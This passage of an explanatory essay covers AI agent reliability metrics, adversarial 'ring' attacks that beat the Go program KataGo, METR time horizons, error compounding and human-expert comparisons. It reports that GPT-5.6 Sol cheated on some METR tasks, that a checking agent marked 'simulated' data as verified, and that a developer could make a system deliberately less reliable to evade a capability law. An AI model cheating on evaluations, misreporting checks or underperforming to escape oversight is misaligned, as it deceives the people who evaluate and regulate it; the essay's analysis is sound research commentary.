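| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
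| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

Mathematicians expect predictability from a colleague with a new proof. An agent that succeeds in 60% of cases can be useful if it recognises the 40% where it fails, because its owner can pass those cases to a person.

The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate estimated from repeated runs. The score is 1 for an agent whose results never vary, 0.36 for one that succeeds in four of five runs, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An earlier version mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

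They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web and handle files. They also used 26 airline tasks from *τ*-bench, the customer-service test, leaving out 24 that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, and again with reworded instructions, simulated faults and altered data formats. Over those two years accuracy rose steeply, while reliability improved a little on *τ*-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents handled broken tools well but often did worse when the same request was reworded.

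Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the latest figures. Across its fifteen agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and the overall reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agent completes 74.6% of tasks, while the most accurate, which completes 80.0%, ranks third in reliability with a score of 0.85.

Comparing the two ranges directly makes the lag look larger than it is. An agent that nearly always fails is very consistent, so weak agents start with high reliability scores and have less room to improve. The least accurate agent in the table scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, which is better than ten of the other fourteen. It is fairer to compare the proportion by which each shortfall shrinks, and on that measure reliability still lags, but by less. Between the least and the most accurate agents, the share of failed tasks falls by about three quarters, while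 the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 falls by about half.

The separate columns support the Princeton finding more strongly than the overall score does. Most of the difference in reliability between those two agents comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.81, while consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77. Even the rise in predictability may have little to do with agents knowing when they are right. The combined predictability score penalizes confident failures, so an agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would go from 0.32 to 0.83 just by raising its accuracy from 16.7% to 80%. On the metric for how well confidence separates successes from failures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the most accurate agent scores 0.54 and the least accurate 0.57. The agent at the top of the table does much better, at 0.75.

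Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about AI agents in general. The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and later models may perform differently. On Thinkingbox, the business benchmark with twenty runs per task, GPT-6 Astra had a lower single-attempt score than GPT-5.4 but was more reliable, passing far more tasks on all twenty runs.

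### Go programs with a hidden weakness

None of these tests includes an opponent who searches for a system's weak point. The clearest evidence of the damage such an opponent can do comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Programs have beaten the best human players at Go since 2016.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo by playing against it. The attacker could feed positions to KataGo's neural network and receive the output, but had no access to its internals. Trained with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the attacker won 97% of games when KataGo played at a setting well above the best human level. It still won 72% when KataGo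 spent over an hour on each move.

The attacker lost easily to amateurs but beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until just before it lost the ring, often until one move before. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the games and learned to use the same strategy without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose.

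KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals trained with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. KataGo would have had an almost perfect record against people over years of ordinary play and any number of repeated runs against normal opponents.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Against a KataGo version from December 2023, a new attacker using a different trick won 91% of games, but only when KataGo searched relatively little. Against a stronger version from May 2024, a variant of the ring attack won 56% even when KataGo searched much more deeply.

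The second defence alternated between training attackers and training the program to resist them, for nine rounds. The program then lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it 81% of the time at a moderate search depth. The third defence used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and that program also lost to ring attacks. The defences stopped known attacks and made the programs harder to beat when they searched deeply, but none removed the weakness, which an average human player can learn to avoid in a short lesson.

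Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on its opponent. It would beat any human champion who played normal Go, so its typical and consistent performance is far above every expert's, but a competent player who knows the ring attack can beat it. Its consistency helps that player, because a fixed program loses to the same trick every time, while a human champion would become suspicious after one or two losses.

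A strict worst-case standard would be unfair to KataGo because Go is too complex for any player, human or machine, to be free of weaknesses. Nobody has trained a program on millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and such a program might well find a weakness. A useful worst-case claim therefore needs a stated limit on the opponent's effort, just as a claim about peak performance needs a stated number of attempts. Tseng and colleagues propose two tests, both of which KataGo failed: a robust program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an opponent that beats it should take a great deal of computing power.

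### When a reliability test clears a dangerous system

The main objection to judging AI by its reliability is that a dangerous system can look harmless. Suppose a law restricts systems that exceed experts at writing cyberattacks, and counts an attack as within a system's ability only if the system succeeds ten times out of ten. A system that succeeds one time in five would pass all ten attempts about once in ten million tries, so the law would almost certainly not restrict it. But a criminal using this system who can test attacks on a private copy of the target would have a 99% chance of getting at least one working attack within twenty attempts.

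A developer could also escape such a law by deliberately making a system less reliable. If a system that always succeeded were altered to fail at random one time in five, its chance of ten successes in a row would drop to 11%, but a user who tried three times would still succeed at least once 99% of the time.

Worst-case tests can also understate what an AI can do. KataGo would fail a test that required it to beat every opponent, but its weakness does not help players who do not know about the ring. An AI skilled at fraud with one exploitable flaw could still defraud anyone who did not know about the flaw. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of a perfect score on more than a quarter of the families of easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. That same month, Anthropic's internal Claude models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A regulator who waited for flawless answers to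 easy questions before calling a system expert would have missed that ability.

A poor reliability score has opposite consequences under different rules. Rabanser and colleagues want organisations to require a minimum level of reliability before they let an agent work unsupervised, so an agent with a poor score would not be allowed to. Under a rule that restricts dangerous abilities, the same agent would avoid restriction because of its poor score. They also warn that a high score does not make a system safe, because an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user never intended.

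The objection applies most clearly to harms that need only one success and allow private retries. It is weaker for harms that an AI could cause only by working for days without a mistake that ruins the attempt, because even a fairly reliable system may fail before it finishes.

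## How errors accumulate over long tasks

A long task gives an AI many chances to make a mistake that ruins the whole attempt. If a job has 1,000 steps and every one must be right, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job about once in 23,000 attempts, although 99% would be an excellent score on most benchmarks.

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. This is the same calculation as for pass^k, with steps in place of attempts.

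| Success rate per step | Steps at which the chance of finishing falls to half | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a system can complete, though people usually cite the same arithmetic as a reason for pessimism about AI agents. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps a system can complete with probability *s* is ln *s* / ln *p*. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one point on a benchmark, therefore makes tasks about ten times as long feasible.

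One study tested models on a task whose difficulty came almost entirely from its length. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then had to add up the numbers for a list of those words. GPT-5 could handle lists of 2,176 words and still be right at least 80% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. If the chance of error is the same at every step and doesn't depend on earlier steps, GPT-5 made an error about once in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about once in 1,900. Both models were then at least 99.9% accurate per step, yet GPT-5 could handle lists five times as long.

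The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every step, that errors are independent, that any error is fatal and that the system can never repair one. Real work often differs from these assumptions in ways that help the AI. A spelling mistake in an email rarely matters, and a programmer who breaks something can see a test fail and fix it. But one error can also make the next more likely, and then the formula overestimates the chance of success.

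A task counts as long here only if its parts depend on one another. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI-testing non-profit METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a wrong answer to one problem doesn't affect the others.

### METR's time horizons

Nobody can count the steps in most real jobs, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time.

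METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If no one has a successful time for a task, METR estimates its length. The suite that METR used until November 2026 had about 230 tasks that could be scored automatically and took people from one second to more than 20 hours.

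Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

A 50% horizon of two hours means that the AI is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The AI itself usually works several times faster than a person. Its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

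In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, at 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific estimate literally.

Models soon became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June, METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks and the estimate depended on how those runs were scored. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating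 counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year.

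The growth trend is much more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with different assumptions about the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. METR also found that leaving out publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.

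As an experiment, METR counted all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves its midpoint toward longer tasks, and there were too few very long tasks to constrain the curve at the long end. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

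Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In a post on the method's limits, one of its main designers at METR reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from an index of general capability rather than using METR's own measurements, so the exact multiples are unreliable. Still, extrapolation error alone would be a hard way to explain a gap that large, and METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work.

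### Why there is no 99% horizon

Many jobs need success rates far above 50% or 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, more than its entire suite had. The rule of three also gives about 300.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If scoring mistakes made 2% of them impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

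Extending the fitted curve cannot make up for the missing data. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's formula would give a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that estimate depends heavily on a few failures at very easy tasks. METR also tried a version of the curve that never rises above 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 tries. A system whose success rate never rose above 98.5%, even on the shortest tasks, would have no 99% horizon.

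### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails fatally in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't already. It determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant, like that of a radioactive atom. Its 50% horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. An agent with a one in two chance of completing one day's work would have a one in four chance of completing two days' work.

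If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about 32% as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth as long. When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon of 15 minutes was about 25% of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise. The constant-rate model also fitted the data roughly as well as METR's curve, while using one adjustable number instead of the curve's two.

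Less than a year later he changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated 4 February 2026, Ord accepts an analysis that Gus Hamilton had published in January. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*L*)ᵏ)

*S*(*t*) is the chance of succeeding at a task of length *t*, and *L* sets the overall time scale. The shape of the curve depends on *k*, which here is a property of the agent, not a number of attempts. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so the further an agent gets, the less likely it is to fail at each step. Ord was persuaded because every model in Hamilton's analysis had a *k* significantly below 1.

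The difference matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The table compares agents that all have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, so the formula simplifies to 0.5 raised to the power (*t*/16)ᵏ.

| *k* | Success on a 4-hour task | Success on a 64-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 6% | about 14 minutes |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9% | about 9 minutes |
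| 0.6 | 74% | 20% | about 50 seconds |
| 0.37 | 66% | 31% | less than a second |

Published estimates of *k* for leading models range from 0.6 to 0.9, and Ord uses 0.6. The estimate for METR's human testers is 0.37, but their results pool people of different ability, which would lower *k* even if each person had a constant hazard rate. A lower *k* raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. Moving from a constant hazard rate to *k* = 0.6 more than triples the chance of completing the 64-hour task, but it also cuts the length of tasks the agent can do with 99% reliability to about a seventeenth.

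The last entry in the table is a reason to be wary of these curves. It implies that a professional who can complete half of all 16-hour tasks would fail more than 1% of tasks that take one second. The curves were fitted to tasks in the middle of the range and may not hold at the extremes.

METR's data do not show which curve is right. When METR tested how well various curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull and several versions of the logistic did about equally well, and a logistic with the same steepness for every model did best. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on general grounds, but notes that its 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the one from the type of logistic curve METR uses. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

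A constant hazard rate is hard to rule out because horizon estimates depend on how the data are fitted. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about 10% as long as its 50% horizon, whereas a constant rate predicts 32%. But METR found that reasonable alternative fits could shorten recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. Together, these changes would raise the ratio to about 30%.

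If *k* stays the same as models improve, which is roughly what Ord reports, all of a model's horizons grow at the same rate, and its high-reliability horizons always lag behind its 50% horizon by the same number of doublings. The 99% horizon needs about six doublings to reach the present 50% horizon if the hazard rate is constant, and about ten if *k* = 0.6. At the seven-month doubling time that Ord used in 2025, this would take three and a half years and six years, respectively. At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports, it would take about two years and almost three and a half years.

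A *k* below 1 does not prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. METR's data record whether an agent completed tasks of different lengths, not when it went wrong. Ord's 2025 paper explains how a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the others. It will succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. If its failure rate on one-hour tasks had applied to every hour, it would succeed at only 0.6% of 16-hour tasks. The hazard rate seems to fall, but only because most of the long tasks the agent completes are the easier ones.

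GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that such mixtures are common. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks taking two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. The risk of failure therefore does not rise by a fixed amount with each hour of human work. Extending an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

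### Errors that lead to further errors

Finding out whether an agent's risk of error really falls during a task requires looking at individual steps. In Sinha and colleagues' adding-up task, the risk rose. In one version, models without a separate reasoning phase received one word per turn and had to keep a running total. Most were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its success rate had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69.

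To test whether the growing length of the conversation explained the decline, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When every earlier total was right, models were still somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Their accuracy fell further as the researchers put more wrong totals into the history. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, in which a language model treats another mistake as the likeliest continuation of a text full of mistakes.

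Making the models bigger largely solved the problem of length but not self-conditioning. Telling a model to check its own answers did not fully solve self-conditioning either. Removing the old answers from the conversation helped much more, and Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were immune, even when every answer in their history was wrong. Self-conditioning is therefore a poor reason to expect today's reasoning models to fail on long tasks, although the study tested immunity in only one family of models on one artificial task.

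Reasoning does not help if an agent ignores evidence it has seen. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems in which several AI agents worked together on questions or programming tasks. In 68 of these runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake that caused the failure before the run ended, but the agents acted on it in only seven of the 68. In one case, an agent assigned to check the results noticed that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

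Noticing a problem was rarely enough to fix it. Something flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and the agents responded in some way in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents got stuck again. Restoring a saved state from just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the fault was already in the plan or the instructions.

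This evidence has serious limits. Another AI, Claude, read the runs and classified the errors, and the researchers did not check how often people would agree with its classifications. But in the 88 runs where they could compare its judgments with human labels, Claude placed the key error within one step of the human label 59% of the time. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it shows what happens when recovery goes wrong but not how often agents correct their mistakes and succeed.

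In the runs with human labels, the fatal mistake began a median of 18% of the way through. This does not necessarily mean that the hazard rate falls, because a run often continues long after its fatal error, which makes the error look early relative to the run's total length.

### Voting on each step

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding redundancy, and the same method can stop errors from accumulating. Suppose three copies of an AI carry out each step and the majority answer goes forward. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and any wrong answers agree with each other, the majority is wrong when at least two copies are:

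3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

An AI that makes an error on 1 in 100 steps has a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. Running three copies and taking the majority answer at each step lowers the error rate to about 1 in 3,400 and raises that chance to about 74%, for three times the work. Five copies would raise it to 99%. These figures assume that the copies make errors independently.

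This all depends on the copies making errors independently. If all three make the same mistake on one step in a thousand, while their other errors are independent and each copy's overall error rate stays at 1%, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps drops from 74% to about 29%. Adding more copies could not raise it above 37%, because voting cannot correct a mistake that every copy makes.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six discs and failed completely with more.

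Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. Each copy received only a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, so earlier mistakes could not affect its reasoning. The system kept prompting new copies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that a copy's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed the puzzle's more than one million moves without an error.

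If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it is the first to lead by *k* votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If a model is wrong once in a thousand steps, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, a task a thousand times as long needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

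The votes must come after each small step. Retrying whole runs, or voting on them, would achieve almost nothing here, because so few runs of a thousand moves would be correct that they would be outvoted or never found. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only marginally increased the manageable length of their adding-up task, since each vote covered a long chain of additions.

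Errors in the million-step run were not fully independent. In a preliminary test of 10,000 moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. But during the full solution, the first two copies both got a move wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding suspicious answers reduced these shared errors. Without this filter, a single move that most copies got wrong could have ruined the solution.

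The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move has one correct answer, and a short computer program could produce the full solution. The experiment proves that a high error rate per answer does not by itself prevent an AI from completing very long tasks, but not that an AI can split a legal case or a research project into steps small enough to vote on. Many of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied came from a bad plan, and copies that vote only on how to carry out a plan will still follow a bad one. Meyerson and colleagues report early progress on having agents vote on the plan as well, but only for multiplying large numbers.

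### How long tasks can change the ranking

If an AI is more reliable than an expert at every step and neither can repair mistakes, the AI is more likely to finish a task of any length, because the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If each is better at different parts of the work, the expert can be more likely to finish some tasks.

A hypothetical project starts with one difficult idea and continues with routine steps that must all be right. The AI finds the idea 90% of the time and the expert 60%. The AI then gets each routine step right 99.8% of the time, while the expert, after checking, gets 99.98% right.

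| Routine steps | Expert finishes | AI finishes | AI finishes if it repairs nine in ten errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 88% | 90% |
| 100 | 59% | 74% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 12% | 74% |

The expert moves ahead after about 225 routine steps because the two error rates per step differ by 0.18 percentage points, a gap that few benchmarks could detect. The AI would therefore clearly outperform the expert on a test of short projects but clearly lose on a test of long ones. If the AI repaired nine in ten of its errors, however, its rate of fatal errors would match the expert's, and its better ideas would keep it ahead at any length.

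A claim that an AI exceeds experts at long tasks therefore needs evidence from long tasks, done with the tools and checks the AI would have in practice. Its score on short tasks and its error rate per step don't show how many of its errors it will correct. That depends partly on how soon mistakes show up in that kind of work. A proof checker rejects a faulty line at once, and a failing test shows a programmer where to look, but a consultant who has misunderstood what the client wants may not find out until the final report.

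The ability to recover from errors also makes AI's unreliability a weaker safeguard against harmful projects that last many days. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each of ten stages will complete all ten without a failure about once in a thousand tries. If failures stay private and its user can check each stage, save the result and repeat only the stages that fail, the project takes about 20 stage attempts on average.

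## Comparing AI and human experts on equal terms

People, like AI systems, have a best result, a usual result and a result that others can depend on. Anyone who claims that an AI exceeds human experts therefore needs to state which of these results they are using for the humans as well as for the AI. They also need to state which experts took part, how long the experts had, what tools they used and how many tries they got.

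### Which human performance to beat

A comparison can set AI against one expert's single try, that expert's best work ever, a group's best answer, or the record of the whole field, and the choice can decide the result. In 2025 a team of mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves solutions by repeatedly rewriting programs, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the field's best known result for 23 of them, about a third, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. AlphaEvolve compares better with a single expert. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team, using AlphaEvolve, needed a day or two, often without expertise in the area.

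A field's record represents peak performance because it is the best of an unknown number of attempts by everyone who ever worked on the problem. An AI attempt that falls short of the record may still be better than anything a living expert could produce in a week. Some records are weak, though, because hardly anyone has tried to beat them. An AI that settles an open conjecture beats the record whether only three people have worked on it or generations of mathematicians have, as with the Riemann hypothesis.

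Percentiles are another way to describe human performance. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that proposed "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), called a system Competent if it matched the median skilled adult, Expert at the 90th percentile, Exceptional at the 99th and Superhuman if it outperformed everyone. The percentiles include only people with the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. The definitions don't specify how many attempts the system or the humans get. However, Morris and colleagues argue that a model that writes code but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

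An AI's percentile depends heavily on which people it is compared with. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that this put them at the 92nd percentile of contestants. It also quotes an estimate that about 20 of the 17 million high-school students in the United States, or roughly one in a million, could do as well.

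The Superhuman level is the hardest to test, because the best performance in a sample depends on how many people are in it. The best of 20 randomly chosen experts is on average at about the 95th percentile of the profession. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 randomly chosen experts to be 95% sure of including at least one from the top 1%. Beating all 20 experts in a trial therefore doesn't show that an AI beats everyone in the profession.

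An AI at the 90th percentile on most tasks would also have a breadth that hardly any human could match. If ten skills were unrelated, only one person in ten billion would be in the top tenth for all of them. Real skills tend to go together, so such people are more common than that, but they are still rare.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses groups of experts instead. To count as superintelligent, an AI must outperform them in every family of tasks, with both sides taking the same tests under the same price caps. Its average lead must exceed a set number of standard errors, for example two. The equal conditions are a strength, but the required lead shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, a threshold of two standard errors is a lead of 4 points on 25 tasks but only 1 point on 400.

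### One hundred tasks

Suppose an AI and an expert face the same 100 tasks. The AI always solves 40 of them, has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of another 40, and never solves the remaining 20. The expert has a 90% chance per attempt on each of 50 tasks and a 30% chance on each of the other 50. Attempts are independent, and when several are allowed, someone can recognise a correct answer among them.

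| Comparison | AI | Expert | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 48% | 60% | Expert |
| AI's best of ten against the expert's single attempt | 76% | 60% | AI |
| Best of ten for both | 76% | 99% | Expert |
| All ten attempts right for both | 40% | 17% | AI |

The lead changes hands three times, although neither side's abilities have changed.

With two tries per task instead of one, the expert would solve 75% of the tasks, almost the same as the AI's best of ten. With three tries, the expert would solve 83%. The AI could not reach that score with any number of attempts, because it cannot solve 20 of the tasks.

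The AI scores higher on consistency because it always succeeds on 40 tasks. The expert does well on more tasks but can fail at any of them, and a 90% chance of succeeding once means only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

Comparing what the same money buys is also fair, and more useful than comparing equal attempts to someone deciding whom to hire. Suppose an expert's try costs $400 and an AI attempt $4. The buyer could get a hundred AI attempts at each task for the price of one expert try, and these would solve practically all of the 80 tasks within the AI's reach. But the buyer must also pay for checking the answers. The AI needs at least four attempts per task to overtake the expert's 60%, so it stays ahead at equal cost only if an attempt and its check together cost no more than $100. A programmer with automated tests would easily stay within that limit, but a law firm whose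 partners read every draft might not.

### When people repeat a task

It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when an AI starts each one with no memory of the others, but the assumption is doubtful for people. An expert who doesn't know a crucial fact today will probably not know it in an hour, and one who has just solved a problem can write down the same solution again.

These two possibilities change the expert's scores in the 100-task example considerably.

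| How the expert's attempts are related | One attempt | Best of ten | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 99% | 17% |
| Every attempt ends like the first | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Independent until the first success, then always right | 60% | 99% | 60% |
| *The AI, for comparison* | *48%* | *76%* | *40%* |

If the expert's every attempt ends like the first, the AI scores higher on the best of ten and lower on consistency. Those results are reversed if the expert's attempts are independent. If the expert remembers solutions, the expert scores higher on all three measures. Real people presumably fall between these cases. They also learn from their failures, which would raise their best-of-ten score further, and get tired or bored, which would lower it.

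The 17% is the least believable number in the example, because a surgeon who does an operation well nine times in ten doesn't have the same chance of failing with every patient. Some patients are harder to operate on, and the surgeon may recognise them in advance and call a colleague.

Testing many experts once each doesn't show how one expert would do over repeated attempts, because it mixes differences between people with variation within one person. Suppose 30% of experts solve a problem on their single attempt. Each expert might have a 30% chance, or 30% might know the necessary trick while the rest would never find it. A randomly chosen expert given ten attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time in the first case and 30% of the time in the second. In a panel of ten different experts, at least one would succeed 97% of the time in both cases.

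To measure a person's consistency, an evaluator can use new variants of a task that need the same skill, so that remembering an answer doesn't help. The AI should get the same variants. If people can learn from their earlier attempts, the AI should also be able to keep notes from its own, although its attempts, like theirs, would then not be independent.

### How contest rules change results

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Terence Tao's July 2025 explanation of how strongly a contest's format affects its results. At the IMO, students work alone with pen and paper, and have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Tao imagined a team leader who relaxes these rules. The leader could give the students several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks, software and the internet. The six students could work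 together, with the leader steering them away from dead ends. The leader could also submit only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if none was any good. Tao thought students who might not always earn bronze under the normal rules could reliably earn gold under some of these relaxed ones.

Handing in the best of six students' answers to each problem could be enough for a gold medal, which took five solved problems out of six in 2025. If each student has a 30% chance of solving any given problem, one student working alone solves 1.8 of the six on average, while a leader who can recognise correct answers hands in an average of 5.3 correct solutions.

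If 20 teams each have a 10% chance of winning gold and every unsuccessful team quietly withdraws, the public will see about two entries, all of them gold winners.

The conditions of the AI entries varied too. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reports that Google's 2024 system took two to three days to reach a silver-medal score, while its 2025 model kept to the students' time limit. Google also gave the 2025 model good solutions to earlier problems and general hints. OpenAI said its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, and that three former medallists graded the answers. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used or whether people had helped.

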